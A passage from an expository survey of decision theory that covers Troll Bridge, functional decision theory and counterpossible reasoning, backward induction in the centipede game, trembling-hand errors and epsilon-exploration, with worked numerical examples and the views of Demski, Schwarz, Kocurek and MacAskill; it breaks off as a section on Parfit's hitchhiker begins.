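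Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. The agent is certain of whatever its logic proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. It must then be crossing because of the chicken rule rather than expected utility, so the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if the logic proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent wades.

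The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the explosion costs only 0.000001, and the agent would ordinarily think there was just one chance in a thousand that the bridge was safe. Crossing would then be worth

0.001 × 10 − 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

which is more than wading is worth. But once the agent has the proof, it is certain of the explosion and refuses. Demski considers this an outright mistake, and he seems right, because the agent has no reason to be certain of disaster apart from an argument that relies on its accepting that very argument. Probabilities do help with some other difficulties that Löb's theorem creates. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use expected utility to study when agents keep their properties over time, a subject where the theorem had caused serious trouble for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard.

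Critics can reply that the problem is unfair, because the troll's behaviour depends on how the agent works. The original argument may fail if we change how the agent breaks ties, and Demski then restores it by changing what the troll punishes. He accepts that each version targets a particular decision theory, but he says supporters of that theory should agree that the troll punishes the agent for acting on a bad reason. Some supporters of deciding by proof disagree, and think it makes perfect sense for the agent to regard its action as controlling whether PA is consistent. Demski says his verdict on their theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to believe this.

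Some readers suggest that an agent that hasn't worked out every consequence of its beliefs could cross because it is 99% confident that the bridge is safe. Demski answers that the agent will lose this confidence when it finds the proof. He claims, without giving the details, that one kind of agent that learns from experience can cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

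Agents of this kind are therefore open to spurious proofs if they lack the chicken rule, and refuse to cross the bridge if they have it. Demski thinks spurious proofs are much more common than troll bridges. One could accept that Troll Bridge is too hard, but in the discussion Demski prefers to give up the assumption that what an agent expects from an action must follow whatever it can prove about that action. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges would then expect to cross this one safely too. A critic objects that if the agent also had a proof that crossing leads to disaster, it would be ignoring conclusive evidence. Demski replies that the agent would never find such a proof, because the argument for disaster works only for agents that would obey its conclusion.

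## Supposing that one's decision procedure gave a different output

An agent that compares its actions by searching for proofs may reject the best one because of a spurious proof. Functional decision theory (FDT) instead uses intervention, in which an agent sets one variable in a graph and works out the effects. In causal decision theory (CDT), that variable is the agent's physical action, while in FDT it is the output of the mathematical function that the agent uses to make decisions.

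Two calculators on opposite sides of the world are adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both displays as subjunctively dependent on the sum. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function if both compute it, so both would behave differently if its output were different. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses the same notion and treats every implementation of a function as giving the same result, even in counterfactual worlds.

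This dependence need not come from a shared history, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic separately and build calculators that agree. It also differs from mere correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, replacing the first with a green one wouldn't change the colour of the second.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

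P is the agent's probabilities, G is her graph, x is what she has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. The formula picks the action a that maximizes the expected value of V. On the right-hand side, FDT(P, G, x) names the node in her graph that represents the output of her own decision function. She can include this node without knowing what the output is. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself, so the self-reference is not a problem.

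The matching formula for CDT is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

Causal and functional decision theory set different nodes, and they also treat observations differently. A causal decision theorist who observes x updates her probabilities on it, while a functional decision theorist uses x to select which node to set, namely the output of her decision function on input x. The difference matters when someone has predicted how the agent would respond to x, as in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

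### One node for the agent, her twin and her predictor

In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, the graph has a single node at the top for the output of the program they share. One arrow runs from it to the first agent's action and another to the second agent's action, and both actions point to the payoff. Setting the top node changes both actions together. If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates, the two kinds of intervention give these values:

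| | Setting one agent's action | Setting the shared program's output |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2p | 2 |
| Defect | 2p + 1 | 1 |

An agent that sets the shared output therefore cooperates, and so does its twin. Neither has to care what the other gets.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function. Arrows run from the function's output to the agent's action and to the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, FDT therefore gives the same values as evidential decision theory (EDT), $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so it recommends taking one.

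The two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. The lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of what the agent will do, so it isn't downstream of her decision function. It does make people love smoking, which Yudkowsky and Soares represent with two function nodes, one for an agent who likes smoking and one for an agent who doesn't. The lesion determines which node controls her action. An agent who likes smoking but can't tell that she does sets the first node. This leaves her probability of having the lesion at p, so her expected gain from smoking is p × $1,000.

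FDT also avoids CDT's odd advice in Death in Damascus. Death's book changes with the output of the agent's decision function, so the agent expects to die in either city and stays in Damascus to save the fare. If someone offers to sell her the coin that Death can't predict, she buys it.

One objection is that an agent who knows she follows FDT can be almost sure that she will take one box, and so 99% sure that the opaque box is full, which seems to give her a reason to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that her function returned "both boxes", and under that supposition the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her action changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

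### Which other facts would change

If the agent's function returns "one box" on this input, it could not have returned anything else. The conditional "if it returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" is therefore a counterpossible, because its antecedent is impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares found that she can't avoid this problem by asking how she would fare with a different decision function. The predictor has forecast the output of her actual function, d. If she imagines using another function, f, while the forecast stays the same, she breaks the connection between action and prediction, as CDT does. To preserve it, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d forecasts f's output instead. She then needs to know what those forecasts would be if d behaved differently than it does.

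The formula doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes the agent already has a graph of what depends on her function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". An experimenter can learn about causal arrows by assigning actions at random, but nobody can assign a function a different output and see what else changes.

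Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles. One is drawing the graph. An agent must find algorithms among the physical processes that carry them out, and recognise its own even if the opponent's program is in another programming language or deliberately hard to read. Finding exact copies isn't enough either. They imagine an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph should have arrows to the opponent's action from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. With the payoffs used above,

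Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the agent should cooperate. (With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the opponent copies the agent more than 75% of the time.) But an agent that looked only for exact copies would find none. It would leave out the arrow from its algorithm to the opponent, and defecting would then come out ahead by 1.

The other obstacle is working out how a change in one algorithm's output affects the rest of the graph. The change clearly affects an opponent whose program refers to the agent's program and copies its output. The effect is much less clear for an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or one that relies on an imperfect model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic the agent's algorithm would break by returning something else, and how that would affect other logical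 statements. They aren't sure these questions are meaningful.

Even simple arithmetic raises the problem. One program adds 1, 3 and 5, another multiplies 3 by 3, and both return 9. It is unclear whether the second would return 10 if the first did. Someone who knows that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² might say it would, while someone who thinks of the programs as two separate calculations might disagree. In a prisoner's dilemma between agents whose programs are equivalent in this way, the answer determines whether each agent expects the other's choice to match its own and cooperates, or treats the other's choice as fixed and defects.

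We can't solve this by joining all programs that return the same output. If the opponent is a program that always cooperates, the agent should defect and get 3. But if the agent's graph wrongly joined the two programs at one node, the agent would expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it would cooperate. The opponent would cooperate too, as the agent expected, so the agent would never discover the mistake.

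A similar question arises about one person at different times. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who values being fit at $1,000,000 and each skipped gym session at $1,000, and who must go a few dozen times to get fit. They think she should assume that if she goes today, she will also go next week, because the two decisions are alike. But the function's input includes her observations, which will differ slightly next week, so the formula gives the decisions separate nodes. She still needs a reason to think that setting one changes the other. *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that until someone can say when two algorithms are similar enough, the theory reliably supports cooperation only between agents with identical source code.

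### Whether people already reason this way

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. An agent also doesn't need a complete theory of counterpossibles, because it only has to work out how a prediction would change if its own algorithm had a different output. People do this fairly well, since they can often tell when someone is predicting them and take it into account.

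The example from mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares need. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it false is considering something that might be true. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output can reason the same way, but this is closer to conditioning on new information than to intervening. In a footnote, they mention a version of FDT that would condition on the function's output, but they set it aside because they had no definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. The example also doesn't show how an agent should reason once it has worked out what its function returns.

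People's skill at dealing with predictors is better evidence that some usable method exists. But a person who thinks "if I were the sort to break promises, she would have noticed" may not be supposing anything impossible.

### Supposing something possible instead

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This claim is contingent, since there are possible agents who choose A in her situation. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter.

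Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops this idea by separating two readings of "my decision algorithm". Similarly, "the number of boxes in Newcomb's problem" can mean the number two, which could not have been odd, or however many boxes there are, which could have been three. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function that an agent uses, which could not have had a different output, or whichever function she would be using. On the second reading, "if my decision algorithm recommended one box" is not a counterpossible, because she could have used a different function. Kocurek argues that FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the lesion case and staying in Damascus.

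The readings are equivalent only if the agent is certain that she would still be using her actual function whatever it recommended. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness. It rarely holds for people, who don't know which function describes their decisions, though it might hold for someone so convinced by a decision theory that she would follow it no matter what. It may also be reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and FDT's supporters originally wanted a theory for such agents.

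The contingent supposition works well when the predictor has studied the agent. If the agent had long been the kind of person who takes one box, the predictor would have seen this and filled the box, which ordinary causes can explain. The supposition works less well if she became that kind of person only a moment ago, after the predictor had left. It also doesn't help with a twin on the other side of the universe who happens to use the same function, because nothing about the twin would have changed if the agent had used a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares want the twin's action to change as well, so they need to suppose that the function itself had a different output. Schwarz and Kocurek therefore show that many familiar cases don't require counterpossibles, but not that FDT can do without them.

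### Keeping the probabilities coherent

Schwarz has three worries about supposing that a function had a different output. The first is that mathematicians accept whatever follows from an impossible supposition. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

The second problem is that the supposition seems to break the laws of probability. An agent who makes it presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because she could hardly calculate anything without them. But those axioms entail that her function doesn't return the output she has supposed, so she would give probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something they entail. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem about when an agent's preferences fit an expected utility rule applies to FDT, but the theorem assumes that the laws of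 probability hold under a supposition.

Kocurek replies that we can state the laws of probability in the theorist's language and the supposition in the agent's. Under an impossible supposition, the agent might use "not" in an unusual way, so that "A and not A" is true in her sense. The theorist can use a separate symbol for ordinary negation and still give probability 0 to A being both true and false in the ordinary sense. The agent then evaluates a counterpossible by considering other interpretations of her words on which its antecedent is true. This answers the charge of incoherence, but Kocurek admits that it isn't a complete theory, because there are a vast number of interpretations to choose from. An agent that reinterprets "my program returns 'cooperate'" still has to decide whether to reinterpret the same statement about its twin's program.

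Schwarz's third worry is that if we suppose FDT gave a different recommendation in Newcomb's problem, we may not be able to hold fixed its advice about other problems. An agent might then choose an action because of the advantages of a different action in an unrelated problem. Kocurek's two languages don't help with this. He suggests elsewhere that artificial agents might learn from experience which ways of evaluating counterpossibles give them the most utility. That might work in practice, but for the agent with the wrong graph in the example above, experience would confirm the mistake.

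### Whether causal decision theory has the same problem

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT involves impossibilities too. When a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box, she holds her decision function's output fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the answer is still 7336. They add that if determinism is true, an agent can take only one action, just as a function can return only one output. In their view, anyone who denies that an agent can control her function's output must also deny that a deterministic agent can control her action.

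Schwarz rejects the first claim. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function returns "one box" and that the predictor has made a mistake. That is possible if the predictor is fallible. The calculator example isn't logically impossible either, because a calculator can break.

The argument from determinism is better as a point about control than about counterfactuals. A deterministic agent acts differently in some possible worlds where the past is slightly different or a small miracle occurs, but no possible world contains the same function with a different output on the same input.

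Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of William MacAskill's critique of FDT, thinks that causal decision theorists will eventually face counterpossibles because physics is mathematics. He points out that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. This is plausible, but the robot would have learned only that the actions match. Causal decision theorists already accept this and deny that it should affect the choice.

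### Whether there is a fact about which function a system computes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a foreign calculator that adds a minus sign whenever ours shows none and omits it whenever ours shows one, so it displays −7336 when ours displays 7336. If the sign means what it means here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of what ours computes. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which function it computes. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would then also depend on how we interpret the simulation, and so would FDT's advice to take one box.

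One can reply that the notation doesn't matter, because someone who works out what one calculator displays can infer what the other displays, whichever way we read the minus sign. Perhaps an agent needs only this kind of inference, from her function's output to the prediction. But the connection has to be more than a correlation, or she would also have to give up smoking in the lesion case. The inference is also most useful before she knows either output, which brings back the problem of an agent who has already worked out her own output.

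A theory that too readily counts systems as computing the same function has another problem. On many accounts of computation, a single physical process runs many algorithms, depending on how we match its states to the steps of a calculation. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm. If the agent supposed that her function returned something else, she would also have to imagine a different economy. Demski agrees that a good account should not have this result. He compares counterpossibles to probabilities, which can guide an agent even if they are partly subjective. He also thinks that other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, require facts about which computations are taking place. But he concedes that a theory is worse the more it leaves undetermined.

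MacAskill doubts that FDT recommends taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor could do better than chance without modelling anyone's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and English people both, and the predictor might ask only where the agent comes from. FDT would then seem to treat the correlation as it treats the lesion, and recommend taking both boxes. Demski is partly willing to accept this, but adds that some of the correlation might have a relevant explanation. If 10% of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, an agent who read it might suppose that the other readers would change their choices along with her, though that might not be enough to change the prediction.

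MacAskill also argues that a tiny physical difference could reverse functional decision theory's advice, since there are many intermediate cases between a lesion and a predictor. Demski replies that any rule for maximising expected utility can switch its advice after a tiny change when two options are almost equally good. This shows that abrupt changes aren't always a fault, but a functional decision theorist still has to say what distinguishes a predictor from a merely correlated cause.

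### Objections to the recommended actions

Some objections would remain even if we had a complete theory of counterpossibles. Schwarz describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face a similar threat again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. FDT can recommend refusing, because if the agent's function returned "refuse", she would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, since she has received it. He understands the counterfactual FDT uses but denies that it is relevant, and he admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

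MacAskill's most striking case involves two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated you. She would have put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and she has left a note saying that this is what she predicted. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, FDT compares

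Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Right: $100

and recommends the left box unless D is more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that when you are certain what each option will bring, you should choose the better one. Demski replies that you should judge the choice by the odds before the prediction, just as a sensible bet at excellent odds was still sensible if it loses. They disagree about whether an agent should set aside what she can see, and a theory of counterpossibles would not settle that.

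However, part of the bomb case depends on the counterfactual. Another commenter asks whether the simulated version of you saw a bomb in the left box. If it saw an empty box, its input was different from yours, so your output on seeing a bomb has no effect on the prediction, and you should take the right box.

Schwarz's example about having children also depends on which facts change. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he prefers a miserable life to never having existed. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a happy life is worth 10 to him, a miserable one 3 and never existing 0, and that if FDT recommended against having children, there is an 80% chance that he would never have been born. Having children is then worth 3, and not having them is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends having children, although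 this would make him miserable.

If the son instead supposes only that he is the kind of person who doesn't have children, his father's choice stays the same, and not having children is worth 10. One commenter objects that the father didn't face the same decision, because his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answers that the son needs only some reason to believe that the decisions were the same. A functional decision theorist could avoid advising the son to have children by letting his output change without his father's, but she would then have to explain why a distant twin's output should change when the father's does not.

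## Adding error so that every option is possible

An agent that understands its own decision procedure may work out what it is going to do. If it judges options by conditioning, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does, it then has no way to value the others. The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will not do A, then P(A) is 0. P(A and B) can't be larger than P(A), so it is 0 too, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that under standard probability theory, an agent that knows its own program can't avoid this problem. The theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and the program's output on a given input is a logical truth. An agent that works out logical truths only gradually can still run into the problem, because it may work out its own output.

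The common fix is to give every action a small probability by assuming the agent might do it by mistake. Suppose the walker leaves her umbrella behind by mistake on one walk in a thousand and takes it on the rest. Taking it is worth 5, leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 otherwise, and the chance of rain is 0.6. She must decide before looking outside. The table shows two ways her mistakes might be related to the weather.

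| When she forgets it | Forgets it, rain | Forgets it, no rain | Chance of rain, given that she leaves it | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often in any weather | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Mostly when the sky is clear | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.1 | 9 |

In the first case, conditioning gives the usual result, that she should take the umbrella. In the second, it gives the result that she should leave it at home, although leaving it on purpose wouldn't keep the rain away. Making the mistakes rarer doesn't help. If she forgets the umbrella once in a million walks, the numbers in the middle columns are a thousand times smaller, but their ratios are the same, so leaving it is still worth 4 in the first case and 9 in the second. Adding error replaces 0/0 with a number that depends on what causes the mistakes.

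### A move that rational play excludes

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A player often has to consider how someone would respond to a move that nobody expects her to make. The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. In this short version, Ann moves first and third, and Bob moves second.

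| Move | If the player stops | If the player passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Bob moves |
| 2. Bob | Ann 0, Bob 2 | Ann moves again |
| 3. Ann | Ann 3, Bob 1 | Ann 2, Bob 4 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting at the end. At the third move, Ann gets 3 by stopping and 2 by passing, so she stops. Bob can see this, so at the second move he expects 1 from passing and 2 from stopping, and he stops. Ann can see that, so at the first move she expects 0 from passing and 1 from stopping, and she stops at once. Both players would have got more if the game had reached the third move. The loss is much greater in the 100-move version that the game theorist Robert Aumann (1998) analyses in *On the Centipede Game*. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1 if she stops at once, but they would get 102 and 101 if they both passed every time.

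Ann stops because of what Bob would do at a move he never gets to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* sets out what the players need to know for the argument to work. Bob stops if he is rational and knows that Ann is. Ann stops if she is rational, knows that Bob is, and knows that he knows that she is. If Bob also knows what Ann knows, he can work out that she will stop, so he is certain that he will never get to move. If she passes anyway, something he took himself to know was false. He can't work out what it was by conditioning on her pass, because he had given it a probability of zero.

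A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The economist Philip Reny argued that the players' rationality can be common knowledge only in trivial games, where backward induction leads through every possible move. Any other game has a move that a player could reach only if the players' rationality were not common knowledge.

### Aumann's theorem

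Aumann nevertheless proved, in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, the game ends where backward induction predicts. The theorem applies to finite games in which everyone can see all earlier moves. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) adds the condition that the game has no relevant ties, which roughly means that players never have to choose between outcomes they value equally.

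In the theorem, a player is rational at a move if he doesn't know of another strategy that would give him more from that point on. Aumann requires players to be rational at every move, including those they know the game won't reach. At the start, Bob knows that Ann is rational and would stop at the third move. Aumann judges Bob's choice by that knowledge, so Bob's only rational choice is to stop.

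Aumann states the usual objection clearly. The argument that Ann will stop depends on what the players would do if she passed. But if she passed, their rationality would not be common knowledge, and the argument would lose its basis. He considers the objection unsound, and in his 1998 paper he avoids it with a proof that assumes only that players choose rationally at moves the game actually reaches. Applied to the short game, it goes like this:

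1. Suppose the game reaches the third move. Ann is rational, so she stops there. Bob knew she would, so when he passed he knew that he was giving up 2 for 1. He was therefore not rational, which contradicts the assumption. The game never reaches the third move.
2. Suppose the game reaches the second move. Ann knew that it would never reach the third, so when she passed she knew that Bob would stop and that she was giving up 1 for 0. She was therefore not rational, which again contradicts the assumption.
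3. The game therefore ends at the first move.

This proof doesn't consider what anyone would do at a move the game doesn't reach. It works for the centipede game, but Aumann notes that in other games the weaker assumption doesn't always lead to the backward-induction outcome. If Ann passes, an observer can infer that the players' rationality was not common knowledge, but Bob has to make a move, and he can't use the proof to decide whether to stop.

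### What Bob should believe after a surprise

Bob needs a policy for changing his beliefs when Ann does something he was certain she would not do. In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) argues that whether a choice is rational depends on such policies as well as on players' initial beliefs. He had already proposed judging counterfactuals by the nearest possible world, and his approach to games is similar. To find out what Bob would believe at his move, we select a situation where the game reaches that move and everyone's strategy from then on is unchanged, though what Bob knows may be different.

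The computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed an example to illustrate Stalnaker's result. Ann and Bob again have three moves, but this time they always receive the same payoff: 2 each if Ann stops at the first move, 1 if Bob stops at the second, 0 if Ann stops at the third, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, they should both keep passing.

But suppose Ann's pass would surprise Bob so much that he would no longer be sure she would pass again. If he thought the chance of her passing again was less than one in three, he would do better to stop and take 1. Ann knows he would react this way, so she stops at once and takes 2. Neither player makes a mistake, given what each would believe at each move. On Stalnaker's definition their rationality is common knowledge, yet they miss the outcome that is best for both. Bob's doubt would be misplaced, because Ann would have passed again.

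Aumann's theorem seems to rule this out, but *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2000) shows that Aumann and Stalnaker are both right, because they interpret "if the game reached Bob's move" differently. Aumann asks whether stopping is best given what Bob knows at the start, including that Ann would pass again, and by that standard stopping is irrational. Stalnaker asks whether it is best given what Bob would believe after Ann had surprised him.

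Stalnaker's question is closer to the one Bob would face if he actually had to move. He could still use backward induction to answer it. In the original centipede game, he could decide that Ann's pass was irrational and still believe that she will be rational from now on. He would then expect her to stop at the third move, so he would stop at the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this belief may be acceptable after one surprise but becomes less plausible when surprises are frequent. By the fiftieth move of the 100-move game, Ann has passed 25 times, so Bob would need a good reason to expect her to stop next time.

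Ken Binmore, who questioned backward induction in 1987, holds that rational players would not necessarily keep to it once somebody has departed from it. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), he argued that Aumann's claim can be justified by reinterpreting "knowledge". That would settle the dispute about the theorem, but Bob would still have to decide what to infer about Ann from her pass.

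### A slip of the hand or a sign of character

In 1975, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed treating a surprising move as a slip. In his model, a player who intends to make one move has a small chance of making another, as if her hand had trembled. Slips at different moves are independent. Selten accepts a combination of strategies as an equilibrium only if each player's strategy is still best when the others occasionally slip, however rare the slips are.

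Suppose each player in the short centipede game slips 1% of the time and otherwise follows backward induction. If Bob gets to move, passing is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03

to him, and stopping is worth 2. For Ann at the first move, passing is worth

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 2) ≈ 0.03

and stopping is worth 1. Both should still intend to stop. Bob can now condition on Ann's pass, because it had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0. But he learns nothing from it about what she will do next. The probability that she slips twice is 0.01 × 0.01, and dividing that by 0.01 gives 0.01, which is the chance he would have given a slip at the third move anyway.

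The result changes if Bob reads the pass as a sign of character. Suppose 1% of people are habitual passers, who pass whenever they can, and everyone else stops except for a 1% chance of slipping. Ann could have passed out of habit, with a probability of 0.01, or by a slip, with a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Bob should therefore be about 50% sure that she is a habitual passer. Allowing for a second slip, the chance that she passes at the third move is about 0.51, so passing is worth

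0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 4 = 2.53

to him. That is more than the 2 he would get by stopping, so he should pass.

Bob's best choice depends on how likely the two explanations are relative to each other. If habitual passers and slips were each one in a million, he would still be about 50% sure that Ann was a habitual passer. If slips were a hundred times as common as habitual passers, he would be about 1% sure, and he should stop. He does better by passing if the chance that she will pass again is above one in three. When both explanations are rare, that means habitual passers must be more than half as common as slips. As with the walker's mistakes, these probabilities affect the advice however small they are.

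Selten assumes that slips are independent, so Bob learns nothing from Ann's pass about her later moves. This is reasonable if she pressed the wrong button, but much less so if she has passed 25 times in a row. If Bob instead takes a player who passes for a habitual passer, an ordinary player who knows this has a good reason to pass, since he will pass too and she can then stop and collect 3. But if all ordinary players did this, a pass would no longer distinguish them from habitual passers, and Bob should go back to stopping.

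### Exploring at random

A learning agent can make some mistakes deliberately rather than having to imagine them. With a small probability ε, it takes a random action instead of the one it rates best, then records the result. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this method, which is usually called epsilon-exploration.

Suppose an agent often chooses between two paths. The left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but the agent believes the right path is worth nothing. Without exploration, it always goes left and never gets the evidence that would correct its belief, much as the agent in the five-and-ten problem never tested the ten. If it picks a path at random on 1% of its trips, it goes right about 50 times in 10,000. Each time it gets 10, so it eventually learns to prefer the right path.

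The method requires many similar choices, so it helps little with a decision the agent makes only once. It is also unsuitable for a choice like whether to step off a cliff, because an agent that stepped off would not survive to use the result.

The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. If it can prove that it won't explore on this trip, it may also be able to prove that it won't go right. Going right then has a probability of zero again, and spurious proofs about it can return. An agent that can tell exploratory trips from ordinary ones may also treat them as different situations. It could learn that the right path is worth 10 on exploratory trips and still believe it is worth nothing on ordinary ones, since it never goes right on an ordinary trip.

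Ordinary computer-generated random numbers may not be good enough, because an agent that knew the program and its starting value could calculate them in advance. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one. This rule resembles the chicken rule, but it requires only high confidence, not a proof.

### The path that only a damaged agent would take

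The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example doesn't explore, and goes right only when its circuits have been damaged. It can condition on going right because possible damage gives that action a small probability, but it then expects the other harm a damaged agent would do.

With invented numbers, let the left path be worth 5 and the right path 10, and let the harm that a damaged agent goes on to do cost 100. Conditioning gives

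Left: 5

Right: 10 − 100 = −90

so the agent goes left. A working agent that went right would get 10. Because this agent always avoids the right path, damage is still the only thing that would take it there, so its estimate of −90 is an accurate description of the rare occasions when it goes right.

Soares and Fallenstein also point out that, conditional on taking the better action, the agent would pay a large sum to have itself reset, because it would conclude that its circuits were damaged. They say that adding uncertainty about the agent's action only partly repairs EDT. The conditional probability is then defined, but it may reflect what would cause the agent to take the action, which is irrelevant to how good the action is.

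An intervention avoids this mistake. It cuts the arrow from the cosmic ray to the action, so the agent supposes that it goes right with its circuits intact. Random exploration helps for a similar reason. Suppose the chance of damage on any trip is one in a billion, and exploration takes the agent right on one trip in 200. Damage then explains only about one right turn in five million, and the value of going right is

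10 − 100 × 0.0000002 = 9.99998.

Exploration works here because most of the "errors" now have a harmless cause, the random device, which has nothing to do with the state of the circuits. The agent is in effect running a randomised experiment on itself.

### The security guard who might steal

In the next example, from Demski and Garrabrant, an interviewer responds to more than the agent's action. An agent that explores at random applies for a job as a security guard, in a world where everyone else explores too. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, even if they thought they could get away with it. She is an excellent judge of character, or perhaps she can read the applicant's source code.

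Suppose the job is worth 50 to the agent and the goods it could steal are worth 10. An honest guard gets 50. If a normally honest guard steals because its random device selected theft, the interviewer could not have foreseen it, and she may see no sense in punishing a one-off theft. The guard then keeps the job and the goods and gets 60. An agent that learns from such thefts will conclude that stealing is better than honesty. But if it makes stealing its normal practice, the interviewer will see this and turn it down, and it will get nothing.

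| | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Honest guard | 50 |
| Normally honest guard, one random theft | 60 |
| Agent whose normal practice is to steal | 0 |

The figure of 60 is a correct estimate of what a random theft yields, and more exploration of the same kind would only make it more precise. Failing the interview may not correct the agent's mistake either. An agent that doesn't get the job has no chance to steal, so it records no new thefts and its estimate stays at 60.

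The randomness that helped with the two paths causes trouble here. It removed the link between the action and damaged circuits, but it also removes the link between the theft and the guard's character, which the interviewer cares about. She responds to the agent's policy, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does.

The agent could explore whole policies instead of single actions. It might occasionally adopt a policy of stealing for a year, fail its interviews, and learn that the policy is worth nothing. This would work if the interviewer considered only the agent's current policy. But she might realize that the agent is honest and is running a temporary experiment. The agent would then learn how people treat a temporary thief, and they may treat a committed thief differently.

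*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) takes a different approach to such cases. Most game theory assumes that if one player switched strategies, the others' choices would stay the same. In a game with translucent players, a player may believe that the others would notice and respond. The paper studies games in which each player believes that the others would still be rational if she switched. It doesn't require her to believe that her new strategy would be rational, since she usually has no reason to. An applicant could use this approach to work out, without stealing anything, that the interviewer would turn down a thief. But she would have to know beforehand how the interviewer would respond, which is the kind of knowledge that exploration was supposed to provide.

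Adding error gives every option a value, but it is the value of taking that option by accident. This hardly matters for the two paths once the accidents come from a harmless random device, because the right path is worth 10 whether the agent chooses it or ends up there by chance. It matters much more when other people respond to why someone acted. In Selten's model, Ann's first pass is worth 0.03 because Bob takes it for a slip and stops. If she passes deliberately, hoping that he will pass too, the value depends on how he interprets a deliberate pass, which she can't learn from any number of slips.

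## Situations that a perfect predictor rules out

In the problems so far, contradictions arose when an agent imagined acting differently. They can also arise from the situation a problem puts her in. The usual example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

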